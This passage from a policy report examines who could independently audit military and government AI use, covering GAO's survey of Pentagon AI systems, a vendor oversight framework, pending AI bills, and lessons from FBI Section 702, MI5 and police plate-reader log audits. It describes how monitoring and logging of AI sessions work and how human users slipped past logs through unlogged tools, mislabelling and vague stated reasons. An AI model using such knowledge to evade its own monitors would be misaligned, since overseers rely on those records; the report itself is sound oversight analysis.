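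| Congressional committee | Party leaders | Congress | Party leaders and voters | Members need none, staff do | Subpoena | Low | High, but releasing secrets is difficult |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President and Senate | Congress | President | Executive branch | Right of access, for counterterrorism only | Small staff | High, if it has enough members |
| CAISI, the government's AI testing centre | Commerce Department | Congress, through that department's budget | Commerce Department | Executive branch | None over other departments | High | Needs Commerce's approval |
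| Federally funded research centre | Sponsoring department | Sponsor | Sponsor, by ending the contract | Sponsor | Whatever the sponsor hands over | High | Needs the sponsor's approval |
| Private cybersecurity assessor | Audited company | Audited company | Audited company, by hiring another | Department | Whatever the assessment covers | High for cybersecurity | Reports to the company and the department |
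| European supervisory authority | Parliament or government | Public budget | Only for serious misconduct | National rules | Can demand logs and documents | Varies | High |

GAO has the strongest position of the American candidates because the president cannot dismiss its head. It is weaker on technical skill and access to intelligence, though other bodies could help with the technical skill.

### The Defense Department's own offices

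The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sets policy and leaves the armed services, agencies and commands to carry it out. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was meant to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. If the division became a reviewer, it would judge systems it is supposed to help introduce.

Until August 2025 the office answered to the deputy defense secretary. It now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael held when he wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. A reviewer there would find it hard to issue a finding that supported a vendor in such a dispute. The department's January 2026 AI strategy also defined Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

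The office could still help an outside reviewer. It has the main responsibility for AI policy, so it may be able to make every unit log the same fields, and the reviewer could then read those logs.

The test office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has more independence. Congress created it in 1983 because legislators did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The law entitles the director to the department's records and requires a yearly report to Congress. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office mostly tests large weapons programmes, and a model that the department rents may never reach it. It would be a good choice to run exercises that plant wrong recommendations to see whether officers reject them, but it has little experience of reviewing how people use a system after it enters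 service.

### GAO's survey of ten AI systems

In October 2026 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, published a study of how the department carries out its Responsible AI policy. GAO did the study in response to a request in a Senate report accompanying the fiscal 2025 defence bill. The policy is based on six "tenets" in a 2021 memo, which cover matters such as governance, requirements and staff. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, said the tenets are not a formal instruction, though the department has signalled that its staff should follow them (NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)).

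Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten parts of the department that GAO surveyed. Five are the department's armed services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force). The others are Cyber Command, Special Operations Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and two intelligence agencies, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Each answered questions about one of its AI use cases. These use cases included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

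EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest public tally of the answers:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their system had none |
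| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said it would happen, three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |

These answers are compatible. A command can include an oversight committee in its guidance while the requirements for a particular system omit monitoring and human control. Contractors build to the requirements, so an omission there probably does more harm than one in a general policy.

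The three "don't know" answers matter most for logging. If the people responsible for a system do not know whether anyone will monitor its outputs, they may also not know what records it will keep. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

An outside reviewer might face two problems reported in the survey. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment, where the most consequential systems are likely to run. The Air Force reported that its industry partners' models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

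GAO also looked at staffing in the Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to support this work. The department had authorised ten posts for the division in 2023, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) gives the same figures. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished.

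The council that coordinates the policy did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a set of tools for generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The council has since resumed meeting but has no charter that sets how often it should meet.

GAO can publish recommendations but cannot enforce them. It recommended that the department write a charter and address the staff shortage. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had agreed by email but had done neither by 22 October. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, some of which were still open in May 2026.

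### What a survey of ten systems cannot show

The department's officials thought their count of 378 use cases was probably too low. GAO's ten were not a random sample, and GAO warned against applying the results to the whole department. Even a random sample of ten would be too small for a precise estimate. If four of the ten had no matching requirements, the true share could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent at 95 percent confidence, or between 46 and 279 of the 378.

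The ten components completed the survey between June and August 2025, though GAO updated its summaries of the cases with information up to March 2026. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, so the survey does not cover how the platform's users behave or whether anyone reviews their prompts.

GAO relied largely on what officials reported about their own projects. These officials had a reason to make their projects look good, so their unfavourable answers are more believable than their favourable ones. The seven officials who said that somebody would monitor the outputs were describing a plan. To find out whether monitoring happened, GAO would have to ask for the alerts, check who had read them, and compare them with a sample of sessions. It could do this in a later study if the logs exist.

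### Inspectors general

The department's inspector general has investigators with clearances and a legal right to the department's records. The office can also investigate the department's leaders. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken the department's rules in March 2025 by discussing imminent air strikes in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app.

The office had only an acting head at the time, because President Trump had dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Signal report shows that a weakened office can still criticise the secretary. But Hegseth declined to be interviewed, and the app had automatically deleted some of the messages, so the investigators relied partly on a transcript that a magazine had published.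 They would face the same difficulty with an AI system whose logs were missing, and they would probably have no published copy to use instead.

The law also lets the defense secretary stop an audit that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. A secretary can therefore block a review of the strike on site 5 but cannot easily hide having done so.

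### GAO and congressional committees

GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. The last full term ended in December 2025, when a senior official became acting head. Congress controls GAO's budget and could use it to pressure the office. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting GAO's funding by about half, but the full Congress did not agree.

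GAO can sue a department that refuses to hand over records, unless the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It might therefore obtain the log of a targeting tool through the courts, but not the log of a model that summarises intercepted messages.

GAO is also slow. Its study of Responsible AI ran from September 2024 to October 2026, and the department replaced its AI strategy during that time. A yearly audit of one system would suit GAO better than a single study of the whole department, because its staff would not have to relearn the subject each time.

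Committees of Congress can issue subpoenas, and their members can see classified information without going through the clearance process. Committee staff do need clearances, and few know how to read an agent's log. Elections also determine who leads the committees. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect many more hearings and subpoenas after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A committee may therefore review its own party's administration less closely than the other party's.

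A congressional committee can review a large body of secret records. Senate Intelligence Committee staff spent years reading more than six million pages about the CIA's interrogation of prisoners. But they worked in a CIA building on computers the agency supplied, and CIA employees searched the committee's side of the system without permission. The agency's inspector general confirmed this in 2014. A committee that reviews AI logs should therefore work on its own machines and compare the logs with hashes that an outside witness holds.

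### The privacy board and the testing centre

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect people's rights. Agencies must give it the records it needs, and it must publish as much of its work as secrecy allows. It would be well suited to review a model that searches the messages of terrorism suspects. Its remit covers neither targeting in a conventional war nor the planning tool that ranked site 5.

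The board is also easy to disable. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct formal business. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members, leaving only one. A reviewer that depends on a quorum needs a rule for empty seats, such as letting members stay until their successors arrive.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. It tests advanced models, largely through agreements with the companies that make them, and probably knows more about how they fail than any other body in the table. But it has no right to see another department's logs. Its appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The office was promoting a bill that would raise this to $100 million and let the centre pay specialists more than ordinary government salaries.

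More money would not make CAISI independent of the executive branch, because under the same bill the Commerce secretary would appoint its director, according to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office. The centre's best role may be to advise a reviewer who has a right to the logs. It could test whether a logged answer fits the declared model, or explain why a filter reacted as it did, without deciding whether the department had broken the law.

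### Research centres and private assessors

The US government sponsors about 40 federally funded research and development centres, including parts of RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Nonprofits and universities run most of them, and many have staff with top secret clearances. Procurement rules give the centres wider access to sensitive data than ordinary contractors have. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with private firms for government work.

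These centres have skills and clearances but no AI product to sell, which makes them promising candidates for a list from which a reviewer could be drawn by lottery. But a centre that works mainly for the Defense Department depends on the department to renew its contract every few years, and usually needs the department's permission to publish.

One way around this is to use a centre sponsored by another department. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories have cleared scientists and supercomputers. They are not always neutral, because the Defense Department also pays them for work and some use commercial models themselves. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. But GAO could hire specialists from such a laboratory to work under its direction. GAO would choose the questions and publish the report, and the specialists would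 not depend mainly on the department under review.

Private assessors already check defence contractors' cybersecurity. Under a programme the department has been phasing in since November 2025, many companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information will need a certificate from an accredited assessor. The assessor checks 110 security requirements, several of which concern logs, such as whether the company keeps them and protects them from deletion. Assessors could use the same skills to check an integrator's part of an AI record.

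The company chooses and pays its own assessor, as factories in Gujarat once did with their pollution auditors. The programme has a separate body to accredit assessors, and it bars them from certifying companies they have recently advised. Similar safeguards failed in Gujarat, so it would be worth adding random assignment and repeat checks. The assessors also examine the contractor's computers, so a company could get a perfect score regardless of what an army officer asked the model to do.

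### European supervisors of police and border AI

The EU AI Act requires each member state to have an authority that supervises high-risk AI used by police, border and asylum services. It must be a data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees of independence. Its members serve for fixed terms, and the government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions of the job. None of the candidate reviewers in the US executive branch has comparable protection.

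These authorities can require a provider to hand over documents, training data and logs under its control, and in some circumstances source code. Police must also send them yearly reports on biometric searches of recorded footage. For EU bodies such as Frontex, the border agency, the European Data Protection Supervisor does this work.

European authorities can often give orders as well as report. In January 2022 the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data about people with no established link to crime. Lawmakers then changed Europol's rules so that it could keep much of the data. A legislature can therefore override even a binding order by changing the law.

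These powers would not help with site 5, because the act does not cover military uses. It is also too early to know how well the authorities will use them, since the rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet. Many authorities will need to hire people who understand language models. Britain is outside this system, and its intelligence services answer to an Investigatory Powers Commissioner.

### Turner's framework for a vendor

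Alex Turner, who has left Google DeepMind, designed *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* with Google in mind but wrote it so that any AI company could adopt it. It forbids using the company's models to attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or to profile people who are not already under investigation. The rest covers how the company would know whether customers were complying.

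It begins with where the model runs. The framework allows three kinds of hosting:

| Hosting | What the company can do | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own cloud | Monitor use, update filters and suspend service | All that meet the two standards |
| Customer's premises, with a permanent connection | The same, through the connection | All that meet the two standards |
| Air-gapped network | Neither monitor nor suspend | Only tasks such as translation, logistics and maintenance |

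In the first two, the company must be able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a violation. On an air-gapped network, the company would supply only models built for a single task, with other abilities removed. The licence would expire after 12 months. Removal does not have to be perfect, but restoring the lost abilities should not be worth the effort.

The framework deals with invisible use by having the company refuse to sell models for it. A company that followed the framework could not provide the headquarters with a targeting model on a closed network. The army could buy one from a competitor instead, in which case the framework would have protected the company's reputation without changing how the army chose targets. The framework's list of safe tasks also includes translation, even though a mistranslated phone call can lead to a strike.

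The company's chief scientist appoints the seven members of the framework's review body. Four come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from a field such as law or ethics. At least four full-time employees support them. The body reviews contracts that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signs them, normally within ten business days. Other contracts can go ahead and be reviewed afterwards.

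The body's findings are mostly advisory. Its decisions are binding only on whether to remove or weaken the monitoring its other work depends on. If five members stand by a finding about the use of force, or six stand by one about profiling, it goes to a committee of the company's board, which doesn't have to act. Turner included some less important provisions, such as escalation to the board, so that the company could negotiate their removal.

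Only two or three members would hold top secret clearances. The rest would stay uncleared so that secrecy rules do not bind the majority. A cleared member would read the classified material and write an unclassified summary of whether the system meets the standard and why. If the other members doubted the summary, they could vote to send in a second cleared person, who could come from outside the company, and compare the two accounts.

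A congressional committee or a panel of experts could copy this method, but it has a legal weakness. The framework assumes the government can't classify the summaries because they are the company's own work. Under American secrecy rules, however, a new document that restates classified information is also classified, whoever writes it. A summary containing only "does not meet the standard" may be safe, but adding the reasons may make it classified. Turner anticipates this dispute by offering the member an outside lawyer and suspending the duty to report if that lawyer confirms a credible legal risk.

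Any employee assigned to a government project can also ask for its compliance status. If leadership has overridden a finding of non-compliance, the company cannot require that person to keep working on the project. An override could therefore leave the company with fewer engineers on the project, which may worry managers more than a number in a yearly report.

The vendor appoints, pays and can dismiss the members of its own review body, whose yearly report goes only to the vendor's AI staff. On the scale from 0 to 3 for control of an auditor, the body would probably score 1. It may be good at stopping the vendor from signing a contract it should refuse, but the public has no particular reason to trust its findings.

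Under the framework, contracts that allow "all lawful use" would have a more independent reviewer, a neutral third party whom the company and the customer choose together to verify compliance. Neither side could impose a friendly auditor. But each could reject every candidate who seemed too strict, and an auditor who wanted more of this work would have to stay acceptable to both. The framework does not specify who pays the auditor or what happens if the two sides cannot agree. A lottery among qualified organisations would remove the need to agree on each appointment.

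### The bills before Congress

Most AI bills in Congress in late 2026 are about the companies that develop the most advanced models. Hashim and colleagues compare three of these bills, which would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself". Her argument could also apply to government departments that use AI, but the bill would place its evaluators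 in the companies that sell it.

An evaluator inside Anthropic might test a new version of Claude Gov before the department received it, which could answer some of the department's doubts about hidden restrictions. The evaluator would still not see the department's prompts, because Anthropic cannot see them. An emergency order to stop a model on an air-gapped network would also be hard to enforce if it went only to a vendor that could not switch the model off.

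The bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could in principle cover actions after a model is delivered, but a person harmed by a secret system would first have to find out that a model was involved. The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent verification organisations instead of government testers. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A bipartisan group's earlier draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to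 retain a licensed private verifier, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Anthropic has pitched a draft bill in which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Labs could pay them as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Banning payment that depends on results is sensible but probably not enough, because a lab that can choose its evaluator can still choose a lenient one.

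Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors, too, will work for the companies they examine.

The annual defence authorisation act is the more direct way to cover military use, since both drafts for fiscal 2027 contain rules on how the department uses AI in decisions about force.

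| Proposal | Who would check | Would it reach military use after delivery? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Not through its evaluators; possibly through lawsuits against developers |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No, as described |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No, as described |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators whom labs may pay | No, as described |
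| Defence act, House draft | Defense Department, under new guidelines | Yes, for AI that influences decisions about force |
| Defence act, Senate committee draft | Defense Department, which would report incidents to Congress | Yes, for human judgment and autonomous weapons incidents |

Only the two defence drafts clearly cover how the customer uses a model, and as reported, both leave the checking to the department. Neither would give an outside reviewer the session logs.

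Congress could fill part of this gap without creating a new body. GAO's 2026 study began with a request in a Senate committee's report, and a committee could similarly ask GAO to read a sample of sessions from one targeting system. The department would have to keep the logs until GAO could read them. To make that requirement binding, Congress would have to put it in the act itself, because instructions in a committee's report do not have the force of law.

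## Auditing secret searches: surveillance and police databases

When FBI staff search a classified archive of intercepted messages for information about Americans, the software records each search in a secret log. US Justice Department lawyers with security clearances review the log entry by entry and report violations to a court. Of all existing audits, this one most closely resembles an audit of how a government uses AI. It is also unusually well documented, because Congress has repeatedly demanded public figures.

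### How the FBI searches intercepted messages

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each year, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, reviews the agencies' rules and their record of following them, but it does not approve individual targets. It can limit or end the programme.

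The agencies are not allowed to target Americans, but when an American writes to a target, the messages end up in the archive. Four agencies can then search for that person by name, phone number or email address. The FBI receives the messages of only about 3 percent of targets, but its searches have caused most of the controversy.

Every search has to pass a legal test. It must be meant to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts that make finding it likely, and be no broader than necessary. Suppose an agent wants to look up an American's email address because a foreign spy has written to it. The agent has to do the following:

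1. Choose to include the Section 702 archive, which the system otherwise leaves out.
2. Label the address as an American's, and say whether it belongs to a sensitive group such as politicians or journalists.
3. Write down the facts that justify the search.
4. Get an FBI lawyer's approval and enter the lawyer's name and the date. For politicians and journalists, the FBI's deputy director must approve too.

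The search runs only after that. Every week the FBI sends its logs to the Justice Department's National Security Division, whose lawyers work outside the FBI, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the department's inspector general. The lawyers cannot enter the FBI's search systems, so they email the agent or the agent's office if an entry is unclear. The FBI's own audit office reviews the same searches. The lawyers report violations to the court and Congress.

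Other agencies have similar checks. At the National Security Agency, lawyers approve search terms about Americans before anyone uses them to read messages. The Justice Department later reviews all these approvals, and ODNI reviews a sample.

### From ready-made reasons to written ones

The reviewers found few problems in the first years after Congress passed Section 702 in 2008, but many more from about 2016. Some agents misunderstood the legal test, and a tool for running many searches at once could turn one mistake into thousands of violations. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's searches, as carried out, did not meet the requirements of the statute or the Fourth Amendment. It also criticised the FBI for not recording why agents searched for Americans, which made the searches harder to check.

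The FBI added a reason field in 2019, but agents could fill it from a menu of common reasons. They continued to run improper searches, including on people arrested during the protests of 2020, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. In 2021 the court questioned whether choosing from a menu amounted to stating facts, and the FBI replaced the menu with a free-text box. Some agents then found ways to read the results without filling in the box. Since September 2023 they have had to fill it in before the search runs.

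Many of the improper searches were accidental. The FBI's systems used to include the Section 702 archive in every search unless the agent excluded it, so some agents searched it without knowing it. The FBI reversed this default in June and August 2021.

| Year | FBI search terms about Americans | Reviewed searches that failed the legal test |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million | About 9.4% |
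| 2022 | 119,383 | About 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No comparable rate |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1%, from April 2024 to April 2025 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No comparable rate |

The 2021 count comes from ODNI's transparency report for 2022, and the later counts come from an official fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The failure rates come from DOJ OIG. The counts include each search term only once. An older method that counted repeats showed a fall from 3.4 million to about 204,000 in the year to November 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. Anyone comparing years has to check which method produced each figure.

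A large part of the 2021 total came from batches of searches for possible victims of foreign hackers, according to ODNI's report for that year, so the fall to 2022 overstates the change in everyday use. The new default probably explains much of the rest. Searches for Americans dropped sharply in the three months after the change, and the court saw no other apparent explanation. The cause of the improved failure rate is less clear, because the FBI introduced new training, approvals and penalties around the same time. The rates also cover different groups of searches, since reviewers used to check samples but since April 2024 have read every search that an agent labelled as about an American.

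In the first year of full review, reviewers read about 9,089 searches and found that 127 broke a rule, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The search total includes repeats, which is partly why it is higher than the counts in the table. Sixty-eight of the 127 failed the legal test itself: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the agent forgot to narrow the search or made it too broad, and 18 because the agent had too few facts. Most of the others lacked a lawyer's approval.

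Other official sources give similar rates. The fact sheet puts compliance at 98.9 percent, and PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the privacy board's staff, gives 98.5 percent for a shorter period. But these figures all seem to rest on the judgments of the same Justice Department lawyers. DOJ OIG did not re-read individual searches, so nobody has repeated the lawyers' reviews the way the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings.

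### Searches that the full review missed

The department reads every search that an agent has labelled as being about an American, but only samples of the rest. In one set of samples, 64 of 10,667 searches labelled as foreign were about Americans, and 57 of those lacked the required approval. Most were probably honest mistakes, but the FBI found that before the 2023 change, one employee had mislabelled a search to read the results without writing a reason.

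A more serious gap came from a tool that left no entries in the log. The FBI's search system had a filter that let agents pick a case number or an account from a menu and see the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the Justice Department concluded the filter ran new searches of the raw archive instead of just sorting results. The FBI then switched it off. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, notes that the FBI had not counted or tracked searches for Americans made this way. The official count of searches for Americans in 2024 is therefore probably too low, and nobody has published an estimate of the shortfall.

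Justice Department overseers learned of the filter in August 2024. The public learned of it in September 2025, when the government released the court's March 2025 opinion. In March 2026 the court objected to other tools that agencies had built for processing messages. The New York Times revealed that ruling, according to The American Prospect (2026).

Even with these failures, audits are better than relying on people to report their own violations. The FBI relies on self-reporting for "assessments", early inquiries that can begin without evidence of a crime. It told GAO (2026) that self-reporting probably undercounts violations, but it had not examined whether other tools could find them.

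### What the audit costs

Some FBI staff now avoid searches they are allowed to make. Witnesses told DOJ OIG that colleagues feared "FISA jail", meaning the loss of access after a mistake, or thought the paperwork wasn't worth it. Several officials worried that the FBI could miss a threat as a result. Sensitive searches that need the deputy director's approval could be delayed for weeks or months, but their number still rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, according to PCLOB.

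The penalties were milder than the nickname suggests. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI judged more than 800 cases, found six employees negligent, and referred one other for possible intentional or reckless misconduct. But staff could lose access while they waited for a decision, even if the FBI later cleared them. A quicker procedure for typing errors would probably reduce the fear without weakening the audit, and the FBI has started to use one.

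Nobody knows how many of the missing searches would have been useful, so the fall in numbers can't be read as a pure gain for privacy or a pure loss for security.

### A lapsed law and a weaker audit office

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when the last short extension by Congress (2026) ran out. Collection continues because in March the court approved the programme for another year, and the law keeps that approval in force until it expires. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that companies must still hand over messages, though some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

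In November the government asked Congress to restore the law. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the bill and asked Congress to require a court order before anyone searches for an American's private messages. The FBI now approves such searches itself.

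The main rules for searches are part of the procedures that the court approves, so they should apply for as long as collection does. The audits are less secure, and fewer people could end up reading the logs even if the logs themselves don't change. A 2024 law required the Justice Department to review every search labelled as involving an American, until 20 April 2026 at the latest. DOJ OIG wanted the department to continue after that date. The FBI's own audit office has always been short of staff, and in 2025 the FBI told its employees that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior post.

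### Britain's judges and inspectors

Britain involves a judge earlier. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister normally signs the most intrusive surveillance warrants, which then need approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge. An agency that has collected messages in bulk generally needs a further commissioner-approved warrant to read those of somebody in the British Isles. American privacy groups are asking Congress for a similar safeguard.

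The judges work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose inspectors later visit the agencies and check how they used their powers. The agencies must by law give the inspectors the information they need. The commissioner also publishes a yearly report, which has described cases where a mistyped internet address led the police to an innocent person. The prime minister can remove passages for security reasons after consulting the commissioner.

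The commissioner does well on most of the seven powers that determine a reviewer's independence. Only Parliament can approve a dismissal, except in narrow circumstances, such as when the commissioner is sentenced to prison. But terms last just three years, so a commissioner who wants another depends on the prime minister. The Home Office, which oversees the domestic security service MI5, also funds the commissioner's office.

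Even this system missed a serious failure at MI5 for years. The law required MI5 to delete intercepted material it no longer needed and to limit who could copy it, but MI5 could not ensure either on some of its computer systems. Ministers and judges kept approving warrants on the understanding that the safeguards worked. Checking whether each warrant was justified was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it lay in how computers stored the material after it was collected.

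MI5 finally told the commissioner about the failure in February 2019, and inspectors investigated. The public learned of it that spring from a ministerial statement, and then in more detail from documents in a lawsuit by Liberty, a civil liberties group. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had held some material unlawfully since late 2014.

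### The number-plate logs

Flock Safety, an American company, sells police departments roadside cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. Thousands of departments use its network, and many let one another search their cameras. An officer has to enter a reason for each search. Every department can download a log of the searches that included its cameras, including those by officers in distant departments.

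A nationwide search therefore left an entry in thousands of logs, which members of the public could request under state records laws. The copies worked rather like roots held by outside witnesses, because even if an officer's own department refused to release its log, a small town in another state might release one that recorded the same search.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported on a log from the police in Danville, Illinois, which researchers had obtained through a records request. It showed local police around the country searching the network for reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. That month a sheriff's deputy in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman and wrote that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said his office was trying to check on her safety, but records released later showed that deputies had opened a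 death investigation into the fetus.

Illinois forbids sharing licence plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion cases, so its secretary of state ordered an audit. In August 2025 the audit found that Flock had given the federal border agency access to Illinois cameras. Flock then paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies and began blocking searches of some states' cameras when the stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion. It also added a menu of offence types and let departments require a case number.

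Blocking particular words mainly stops officers who are honest about why they are searching. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, collected logs of about 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found hundreds connected with protests. It could identify these only because the officers had mentioned the protests. Many other officers had entered a vague reason such as "investigation", which could be used for a murder case or for a search motivated by a personal grudge.

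The name in the log can also be wrong. In January 2025 someone used an Illinois police officer's account to run immigration searches for a federal drug enforcement task force, so the log showed the officer's name instead of the name of the person who ran the searches.

In early 2026 prosecutors charged a Milwaukee officer with searching about 180 times for the license plates of two people, one of whom the officer was dating. According to the criminal complaint, the officer gave "investigation" as the reason. One of the two people discovered the searches on a website that lets drivers look for their own plates in released logs. The alleged misuse could be detected from the plate, the officer's name and the number of searches, but not from the stated reason.

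Flock has reportedly since removed officers' names and license plates from the logs that let departments see one another's searches. The company has a fair argument that publishing plates could expose an investigation or a victim. But cases like the one in Milwaukee will be much harder to find if outsiders can't see who searched for which plate. It would be better to hide these fields from the public but show them to a reviewer outside the police.

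Flock has introduced a menu, whereas the FBI abandoned its own because it revealed too little. The Texas deputy could have picked "death investigation" from such a menu. A menu makes millions of searches easier to sort, but free text can reveal what an officer was thinking, so a system should have both. It should also require a case number, the only one of the three that a reviewer can check against another record.

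### How violations come to light

| Violation | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's improper searches for Americans | Justice Department reviewers reading the logs | About two years from the rise in violations to the court's ruling, and three more to the main fixes |
| FBI's unlogged filter | Justice Department overseers learned of the tool | Start unknown; 13 more months until the public knew |
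| MI5's unlawful storage | MI5 reported itself | More than four years |
| NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records | Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents in 2013 | About seven years under court orders |
| Police searches for immigration enforcement | Logs released under records laws | Months |
| Milwaukee officer's searches | A person searched for, using released logs | Less than a year |

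The logs were best at exposing misuse of a system that reviewers already knew about, and helped little with an unlogged tool or a badly managed storage system. The phone records posed a different problem. The surveillance court had been approving the programme since 2006, so a reviewer checking the NSA against the court's orders could have found every search compliant. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never authorised the programme, which was possible only because Snowden had made the programme public.

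Six cases are too few to show how often each method works, and the table omits violations that nobody discovered. But the cases do suggest that a log reviewer should also receive reports from staff, be able to inspect the computers, and see the legal opinions behind a programme.

How quickly problems became public depended more on who could read the log than on its quality. Flock's logs were cruder than the FBI's, but journalists exposed the immigration searches within months. The FBI's log is secret, and even after reviewers found violations, the public often waited a year or more to read the court's opinion. A military log can't be public, but a deadline for publishing a summary would shorten the wait.

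### Where a conversation differs from a search

An FBI search has a subject, such as an email address, and a legal test that a lawyer can apply to it, but conversations with a language model often have neither. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a foreign arms dealer's messages and then asks which of the dealer's contacts seems most likely to help him. The model names an American the analyst has never heard of. The analyst typed no name that needed a label and had no facts about this person to write down beforehand. A lawyer who approved the first request could not have known that the second would identify an American.

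It isn't clear whether having a model read two hundred messages and compare the people in them counts as a search for an American. The FBI and the Justice Department had trouble classifying a simple filter, and this is harder to classify.

Existing rules can cover part of this. When the model's software fetches messages from an archive, it sends a query that the archive can log and restrict as it would a person's. Agencies should decide whether these queries count as searches before they install such software, so that they don't repeat the mistake made with the filter.

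An agency could apply the rule on independent facts from Turner's framework to the model's conclusions about people. When the model singles out an American, the analyst would have to write down independent facts before asking anything further. A lawyer could apply a test at that point, and a reviewer could later check the answer. This would depend on the analyst or the software recognising that the person is American, which the FBI's mislabelled searches show is not always easy.

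Reviewing AI use would also take far more work. The Justice Department's full review covered about 25 searches a day, and at most 2,500 FBI employees used the archive that year. GenAI.mil received tens of millions of prompts in five months. Reviewers could still read every session that searches a sensitive archive for information about an American, but they would have to sample most other uses.

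## Inspecting secret sites without learning their secrets: arms control

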